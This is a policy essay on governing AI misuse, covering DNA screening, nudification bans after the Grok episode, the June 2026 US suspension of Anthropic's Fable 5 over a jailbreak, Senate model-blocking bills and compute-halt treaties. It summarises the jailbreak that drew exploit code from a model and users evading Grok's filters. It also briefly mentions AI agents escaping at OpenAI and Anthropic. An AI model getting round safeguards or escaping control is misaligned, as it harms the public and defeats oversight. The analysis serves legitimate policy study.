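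Screening does nothing about attacks that don't involve ordering DNA, such as those using a pathogen stolen from a laboratory or collected from nature. Gronvall notes that biologists can also modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Screening also doesn't address chemical weapons, hacking or fraud. Other physical controls can cover some of the biological attacks that screening misses. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* discusses tracking dangerous materials and controlling which staff can use them, which also prevents accidents. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens.

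Customer checks are also weak against people with good credentials. The virologists in Anthropic's chikungunya case were working scientists, and a supplier that asked for their institution and research purpose might have accepted their answers. A state can bypass suppliers by using its own laboratories and machines. Vaccines and better-prepared hospitals, which Gronvall also recommends, would help more against such attackers than stricter checks on orders.

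## Outlawing one harmful use: bans on AI nudification

AI nudification turns an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic naked one. It has far fewer legitimate uses than DNA synthesis, where orders are hard to screen partly because the same gene can be used for a vaccine or a weapon. A government can ban nudification without deciding how capable an AI model may be. The EU, the US and the UK all have laws against it, which apply at different steps of the Misuse Chain: supplying the tool, making the image or publishing it.

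### Grok and the scale of the problem

EU lawmakers class AI-nudified images as sexual violence and cite the risk of lasting psychological harm. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the ban, said the victims are overwhelmingly women. Some offenders use the images for blackmail.

Nudification was common before 2026. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in 2024, the sites had received about 200 million visits in six months, though visits don't measure how many images were made.

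Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included images of people in swimwear and did not separate edited photos of real people from images of invented people, so it does not show how many victims there were.

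In January 2026 X limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. xAI has since begun suing users it accuses of evading its filters, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The company says its Grok Imagine tool has "rigorous protections" against such images. Minnesota, which is defending its nudification ban against xAI in court, says products like Grok Imagine generate a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material.

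### Five rules compared

The EU ban is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act. In the United States, the federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has separate rules for people and platforms, and Minnesota passed a state ban on nudification tools. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made creating nudified images a crime in England and Wales.

| Rule | What it forbids | Who is liable | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
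|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Supplying an AI system for these images, or using one professionally to make them | AI providers and professional users | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2026 |
| Take It Down Act, criminal part | Publishing an image or threatening to | The person who publishes or threatens | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor | 19 May 2025 |
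| Take It Down Act, platform part | Failing to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Sites and apps that host users' content | $53,088 per violation | 19 May 2026 |
| England and Wales | Creating an image of an adult, or asking someone to | The person who creates or asks | A short prison sentence, a fine or both | February 2026 |
| Minnesota | Letting users make an image | Site operators, software developers and others | $500,000 per violation | 1 August 2026, on hold since 2 October |

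### The EU ban on tools

The EU ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not supply an AI system in the EU if making such material is the system's purpose. It also may not supply a general system if all of the following are true:

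- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it.
- They can do so without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A dedicated nudification app is therefore illegal, while a general image generator is legal if its developer gives it adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A company also has to correct misuse that it observes or others report. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it.

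Nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will interpret "adequate". The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The ban allows medical imaging, obvious cartoons, nudes of people who don't exist, and clothes try-on apps that don't expose intimate parts. Users can also brighten or crop an existing nude photo, as long as they don't expose more of the body. Testers can check whether a system produces child abuse material if national law gives them the right to. Without that exception, a company could break the law by testing whether it was complying.

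Professional users are liable only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo therefore probably falls outside the ban, but may still be breaking a national criminal law.

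Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That could hurt a large company like xAI. But for small and medium-sized firms, the AI Act uses the lower figure. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000, which might not make its owner stop.

### The US law on publication

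The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a sexual fake that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real image. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the victim didn't consent to publication, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. If the victim is a minor, prosecutors must instead show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. The Act also covers real intimate images. Courts must order convicted offenders to pay restitution and give up any profits.

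The exceptions cover police work, medical and scientific purposes, legal proceedings and people who report abuse. Fakes of adults are also exempt if they depict a matter of public concern.

This law doesn't make it an offence to create an image and keep it. That limits its use against nudification websites, which can return the picture privately to the customer, and the victim may never learn that it exists.

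Platforms have a separate duty to remove an image when a victim sends a signed request that identifies it and states a good-faith belief that someone published it without consent. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026.

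### UK law on making the images

In England and Wales, sharing intimate images without consent, including fakes, was already a crime when the Grok images appeared. Creating or requesting a fake without consent became an offence a few weeks later, on 6 February 2026. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that anyone shared the image. A defendant who reasonably believed that the person depicted consented is not guilty, and a reasonable excuse is also a defence.

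This closes the American gap for private images, but the crime is harder to discover. An image on somebody's phone is discovered only if the victim sees it, a friend reports it or the police search the phone for another reason.

The British government wanted to intervene even earlier against child abuse images. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed making it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce them, with up to five years in prison. A ban on possession can cover someone running a private copy of a model at home, whom the EU's rules would probably miss because they apply to suppliers and professional users.

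The laws also don't cover many of the images that caused the outrage. The EU regulation exempts realistic pictures of partly naked people if no intimate parts are visible and nothing sexually explicit is happening. The American definition requires exposed intimate parts or sexual conduct. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini is therefore usually outside both laws, even if its maker meant to humiliate her. Covering such pictures would protect more victims but also make ordinary swimwear advertising and holiday photo editing legally risky.

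### Enforcement so far

By July 2026 the US Justice Department had successfully prosecuted three cases under the Take It Down Act, according to a Court Watch report described in Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Each defendant had targeted several women. Court Watch expects many more cases but doubts the law will do much about isolated ones, such as when a man makes images of one former girlfriend.

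Deterrence depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. If a hypothetical 30,000 Americans published such images in the law's first 14 months and federal courts convicted three of them, the average offender would have faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of federal conviction. Even with the maximum sentence of two years, the expected punishment would be less than two hours in prison. State prosecutors bring cases too, but three convictions can't deter many people unless would-be offenders expect far more to follow.

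Authorities have also acted against websites. In May the FTC warned 12 nudification sites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The warnings concerned the duty to remove images on request, so a site could comply and still sell new ones. In June the Justice Department seized domains that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

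App stores can cut off many customers at once by removing nudification apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found about 100 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could digitally undress people, and both companies removed some of them. The apps' presence suggests that the stores enforced their own rules poorly.

It is too early to say whether the EU ban has reduced the number of images or the traffic to nudification sites. A fall in traffic alone wouldn't show that people were making fewer images, because users could have moved to general chatbots or to models on their own computers. Surveys of victims and reports to police would be better evidence, though reports may rise at first because more people know that the images are illegal.

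### Does a narrow ban spare legitimate developers?

The EU regulation states that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. The ban is therefore a misuse safeguard rather than a development limit. Companies can keep building better image models if they protect each one against this misuse.

Banning dedicated nudification apps does almost no harm to legitimate users. For general image generators, the harm depends on how the developer complies. A filter can detect a naked body but can't determine from a photo whether the person in it consented, so it can't distinguish an adult performer editing her own pictures from a stranger who has stolen them. A developer could collect proof of consent, but most will find it cheaper to block all realistic nudity. Artists and sex educators would then lose a tool that the law allows them to use.

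Minnesota's ban puts more pressure on developers. It forbids them to let users alter a photo of an identifiable person to show a realistic intimate body part that wasn't in the original. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes it as a strict-liability law, meaning a company can be liable even if it didn't intend the result and wasn't careless.

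Suppose that users ask an AI image editor a million times to undress someone in a photo, and its filter stops 99.99% of the attempts. The remaining 100 images could cost the company $50 million in Minnesota. In the EU, the same company might owe nothing, because its safeguards could well count as adequate. A developer who faced Minnesota's rule everywhere might stop offering image editing altogether, in which case a law against one use would work much like a restriction on a whole type of AI product.

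The Minnesota Senate passed the state's ban on AI nudification unanimously, and only one House member withheld support, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). xAI sued in late July, arguing that the ban restricts free speech. Minnesota replied that the law is narrowly tailored, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026).

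A federal judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. Neither decision settles whether the ban is constitutional.

Some people who despise nudification apps also object to Minnesota's ban on them. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, argues that people who make or use the apps deserve to be shunned, but that the ban is overbroad and lets Musk pose as a defender of free speech. Requiring reasonable safeguards, as the EU does, would address part of this objection. It would also give victims less recourse, since a company with good filters would owe nothing for the images that got through.

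### Satire and wrongful removals

The EU regulation acknowledges that the ban interferes with free expression but calls it proportionate, because it applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. It has no general exception for satire. A cartoon of a naked president is legal, but a tool for making photorealistic images of one isn't, even if the scene is obviously impossible. American prosecutors would have to show that such an image wasn't a matter of public concern. The EU rule seems reasonable to me only because satirists have many other ways to mock a president, while private people have few ways to protect themselves from a convincing fake.

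The Take It Down Act creates a different risk for lawful speech. A platform that wrongly keeps an image up risks a $53,088 penalty, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from claims. Even a 1% chance of a violation has an expected cost of about $531, more than almost any single post earns. A platform will therefore tend to remove whatever people complain about. The exception for matters of public concern covers the crime but not the removal rules, and the Act gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal.

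Supporters can reply that delay hurts victims more than a wrongful removal hurts posters, because every hour gives others time to copy the image, while a platform can restore a lawful post later. That justifies a short deadline but not the lack of an appeal. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline and let the poster contest the removal afterwards.

### Open models and foreign websites

Open-weight image models are harder to regulate, since users can remove their filters. Under the EU regulation, what corrections are reasonable depends partly on the developer's release strategy. Much will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If a user can delete a filter with one line of code, the developer could hardly rely on that filter as a defence. If a user has to retrain the model on nude photos, the original developer has a much better defence, and anyone who supplies the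 retrained version for nudification breaks the ban.

The EU ban also applies to foreign companies that supply their systems in the EU, but fines are hard to collect from anonymous operators abroad. App stores, payment companies and domain registries are easier to reach, and losing their services can ruin a business that depends on casual customers. These intermediaries can't do much about a free model that somebody has already downloaded. For that person, the remaining deterrent is punishment for making or publishing nudified images.

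### Why punishment suits this harm better than a mass-casualty attack

Anderljung and Hazell's reason for acting late is that more facts are available by then, and it applies well here. A court can ask the victim whether she consented and look at what the defendant did with the image. The offender is often someone she knows, who could lose a job or a place at school. Removing the image can still limit the damage, though it can't make people forget what they saw.

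A law that deters only some offenders is still worth having. Suppose that 10,000 people would each make fake nude images of a different person, and that the threat of prison stops 70% of them. The law would spare 7,000 people, though 3,000 would still be victims.

Now suppose that ten people want to release a pathogen that could kill a million people, and the same threat stops seven. Three would still try, and one success would be a catastrophe. The threat would probably stop fewer than seven, because some attackers expect to die and others have a government's protection. No court could compensate that many victims.

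Preventing an engineered pandemic can justify considerable burdens on honest biologists. A single nudified image does far less damage, so it is hard to justify severely limiting a general image model to prevent every such image. Banning dedicated nudification apps is easier to justify because it prevents little legitimate use.

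## Government power to block a model: US export controls and the Senate bills

Under the EU's nudification ban, a company can supply an image generator only if its safeguards are adequate. A government can apply a similar test to a whole frontier model and keep it off the market until it passes. The United States did something like this to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, using export rules written for other purposes. Congress has since been debating whether to create a specific power to block models.

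### The June 2026 suspension

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 13 June | David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gives the administration's account |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the Commerce Department's letter |
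| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government over the order |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power. They had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On Friday 12 June officials called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

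Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a post in which Sacks compared what the jailbreak unlocked to a cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, previously known flaws.

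Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also feared Chinese users would use the jailbreak to get the model's hacking skills or copy the model by distillation. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks of the model spreading, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

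Anthropic later tested whether its own older models and competitors' models could reproduce the findings. It reports that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers have access to those models and could check it. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. On the public evidence, the jailbreak seems to have added little to what a hacker could already do, though officials may have had information they didn't share.

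### Why everyone lost access

The order covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad. Under the export rules, these are people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it could comply only by turning both models off.

Nationality is a poor guide to malicious intent. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Danish hospital's security team lost access. The order makes more sense as a nonproliferation measure than as a safeguard against misuse, since its aim was to keep a capability away from rival states.

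It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem and, over time, would make it harder for American AI companies to hire from abroad.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned clients that had built Fable 5 into their products to look for internal tools and customer services that called the models automatically. Switching to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, could keep a service running, but a company might first have to check that its contracts and data rules allowed the change.

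Nobody has published an estimate of the suspension's total cost. If 20 million people used Fable 5 and a weaker substitute cost each of them 50 cents a day in lost quality, they would lose $180 million over 18 days. The suspension would then be worthwhile if it had a 1% chance of preventing an attack that did more than $18 billion of damage. But if nine out of ten attackers could get the same help from another model, it would need a 10% chance of stopping those who couldn't. The case for the suspension therefore depends heavily on whether other models offered attackers the same help, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

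### Whether using a model is an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's legal basis. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

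The letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China and Russia. Commerce applied the order to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably count as an export. But an ordinary user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, without ever receiving the weights.

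Harvard Law Review compares this to software. Under the export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can be an export, but giving them the finished program isn't, even though a skilled person can, with much work, partly reconstruct the source code from it. This exemption weakens one reply the government could make, that a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy.

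Rozenshtein considers another argument, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That could justify controls on those answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block them. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

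Anthropic could have applied for a licence or sued, but a lawsuit would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion Legaltech sued, which gave a judge little reason to decide whether the controls had been lawful.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, gives the best defence of the government's speed. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous skills, the cautious response is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This is reasonable if the dispute is settled quickly, but the law set no deadline for settling it, and the suspension lasted 18 days.

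### The new classifier

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained an additional classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may produce information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new jailbreaks, or even variations on the old one.

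The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak exposed only ordinary defensive work, the classifier interrupts programmers more often while adding very little protection.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment helps Anthropic's reputation, but if the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government needed the model withdrawn for everyone.

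Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may matter more than the classifier, because they let officials object before hundreds of millions of people have access to the model.

### From one letter to an approval system

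Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that created a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners who would get it early. The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. An attempt this autumn to get 45 days of access before release failed.

The June controls made the voluntary framework harder to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at what it said was the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced Fable 5's return, he said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Kessler testified that companies now know his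 bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the executive order's process (S&P Global, 2026).

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet. The think tank gives the example of a president who, before an election, secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

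Before June, the Defense Department had tried to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was fighting this in court. Sacks denied that the export controls were related to that dispute. A published standard would make suspicions of a link easier to test, because people could compare how officials treated Anthropic and its competitors.

### The proposals since September

| Measure | Who can block a model | Evidence | When |
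|---|---|---|---|
| June export controls | Commerce Department | Its own unpublished assessment | After release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, if a company won't take part in testing | Federal testing programme | Before release |
| Negotiated Senate draft | The government | Safety tests, by testers still in dispute | Before release |
| White House accord | Nobody | Outside audits and board reviews | No set point |
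| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | When the risk is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Audits by independent verifiers | When the risk is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Before internal use or release |

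Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in 2025 to set up a federal programme that would test and monitor advanced AI. Companies that did not take part would be barred from deploying such systems. In mid-September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

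Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms that sources gave Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Under one version, the commerce secretary could ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

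The senators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. This matters because a company that chooses its own tester can pick a lenient one, while a government that does all the testing can delay a model by understaffing the office. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

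On the day that report appeared, the White House announced a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord's four commitments originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

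Under the accord, nobody can block a company's model, so the company has nothing to appeal. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing audits, so a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor in December and still release several models before the first audit is done. If an audit found a serious problem, the government would still have the export controls it used in June.

The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes Anthropic's own proposal, a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies against another sudden letter, but it would be slow in an emergency. The draft would not require evaluators to have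 a licence, and it would override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

### The three bills of December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills that were under consideration in early December. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and there is now a revised version from Trahan alone. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the negotiated Senate draft, none of them would override stronger state laws.

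The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can release its model unless the government intervenes. Suppose companies finish 30 models in a year and the evaluators have time to examine only 20. The MONITOR Act's licensing would make the other ten wait, including any harmless ones, while under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, companies could release all ten unexamined, including any dangerous ones.

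The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds used in the Belfer Center's pre-mortem. The June jailbreak almost certainly would not have met that standard if Anthropic described it accurately.

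The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve, and Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Those provisions would limit development. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get an emergency power to halt models, but most other rules would start only 18 months after the bill became law. Open-weight models will have matched today's best models at hacking well before then if their current lag holds.

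Companies could normally challenge a regulator's decision in court under any of these bills, since federal courts can review most agency actions unless Congress says otherwise. But a lawsuit could easily take six months, and a frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in that time, so even a successful challenge may come too late to help.

None of the proposals had become law by early December. Bills lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help, but Trump has dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax and says nothing will stop AI development during his term. For now the government has to rely on voluntary agreements and a legally uncertain export power.

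### Between a safeguard and a ban

A rule that lets a government block a release is partly a misuse safeguard. Officials may block a model because its filter is weak, and the company can often get approval by improving it, as Anthropic did. The rule therefore gives companies a strong reason to invest in safeguards before launch.

A block withholds the whole model, including the answers a filter would allow. When Fable 5 was blocked in June over a dispute about hacking, translators and accountants lost access too. A narrower order could have let them keep most of what they used. A statute could require officials to consider a stricter filter or a restriction on one group of users before they withdraw a model completely.

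A block on release also leaves the company free to continue development and train a better model. The lost revenue may slow its next project, but a rich company can absorb a delay of a few weeks.

The standard for release determines how closely a safeguard requirement resembles a limit on development. Since no company's filters stop every jailbreak, Anthropic says that blocking models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases across the industry. A rule that blocked only models with a severe, broadly useful jailbreak would stop far fewer releases. Anthropic's severity scale could help officials apply such a rule, though a government should be wary of using a scale designed by a company it regulates.

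### What a release gate can and can't catch

The best argument for giving governments this power is that companies have a commercial interest in judging their own safeguards favourably. A competitor may release its model next month, and a delay can be expensive. Government testers don't have that incentive, and they may know about threats that a company can't. Amodei himself argued, days before the suspension, that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable.

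Blocking is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. To prevent the misuse of an open model with dangerous skills in biology, a government has to act before release. American law can stop American developers from publishing their weights, but it can't stop a company in Beijing.

The power to block a model also does not cover risky use inside companies if it applies only to release, as the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out. The AI agents that escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, did so without any public use. An employee could also misuse a powerful unreleased model, or a thief could steal it. Strict release rules might increase these risks if companies responded by keeping their best models internal for longer. The SAFE AI Act would partly address this by requiring tests before internal use, but it would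 also put government staff inside private laboratories.

Opponents of restrictions can cite the June suspension as an example of what they fear. It had all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's marks of an extraordinary intervention: it was precautionary, restricted people who had harmed nobody, and bypassed the normal process of government. A statute would remove only the third, but a public standard and an independent review would make the power much harder to abuse. Rejecting every bill wouldn't free companies from such interventions, because the administration has already shown that it can take a model offline without either safeguard.

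## Halting or capping development: what it would do about misuse

Blocking a model's release doesn't stop the company from training a better one, so supporters of a halt want governments to stop the training too. The most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its researchers expect superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Misuse is one of their reasons for a halt, but their main reason is that people could lose control of the AI.

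### How a halt would work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
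| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have prohibited it. A much higher limit might not restrain anyone. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to control the chips:

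1. Intelligence agencies and police find existing AI chips from sales records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers.
2. Owners move them into monitored data centres. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips elsewhere, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Governments track new chips from the few factories that make them.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, which is called inference. At first they need physical access, but tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could later do some of this work.
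5. The United States and China each verify the other's compliance for themselves.

The 16-chip limit makes a secret run slow. At the speed that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for an H100, 16 chips would complete a prohibited run in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.34} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

or almost six years. They could complete a run of 10²² operations in about three weeks, so the plan is safe only while runs of that size can't produce a dangerous model.

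That may not last long. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in about four years at the slowest rate, or in little more than one year at the fastest.

For this reason, the treaty also bans research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to interview. But interviews would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that could lower the computing limit as methods improve.

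Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and in extreme cases possibly military force. The halt would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues also suggest strong controls on misuse as a condition for ending the halt.

### Which steps exist today

In July 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rated the technical readiness of each measure. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, even if no one has adopted the measure.

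| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Export controls cover some sales, but smuggling continues |
| Inspecting data centres | High | No international inspectors |
| Setting a computing limit | High | No international limit on training |
| Outside evaluation of models | High | Mostly voluntary |
| Monitoring built into chips | Low | Not yet secure against a determined state |

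Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. But Anthropic can withdraw that access, and a rival government would want to send its own inspectors.

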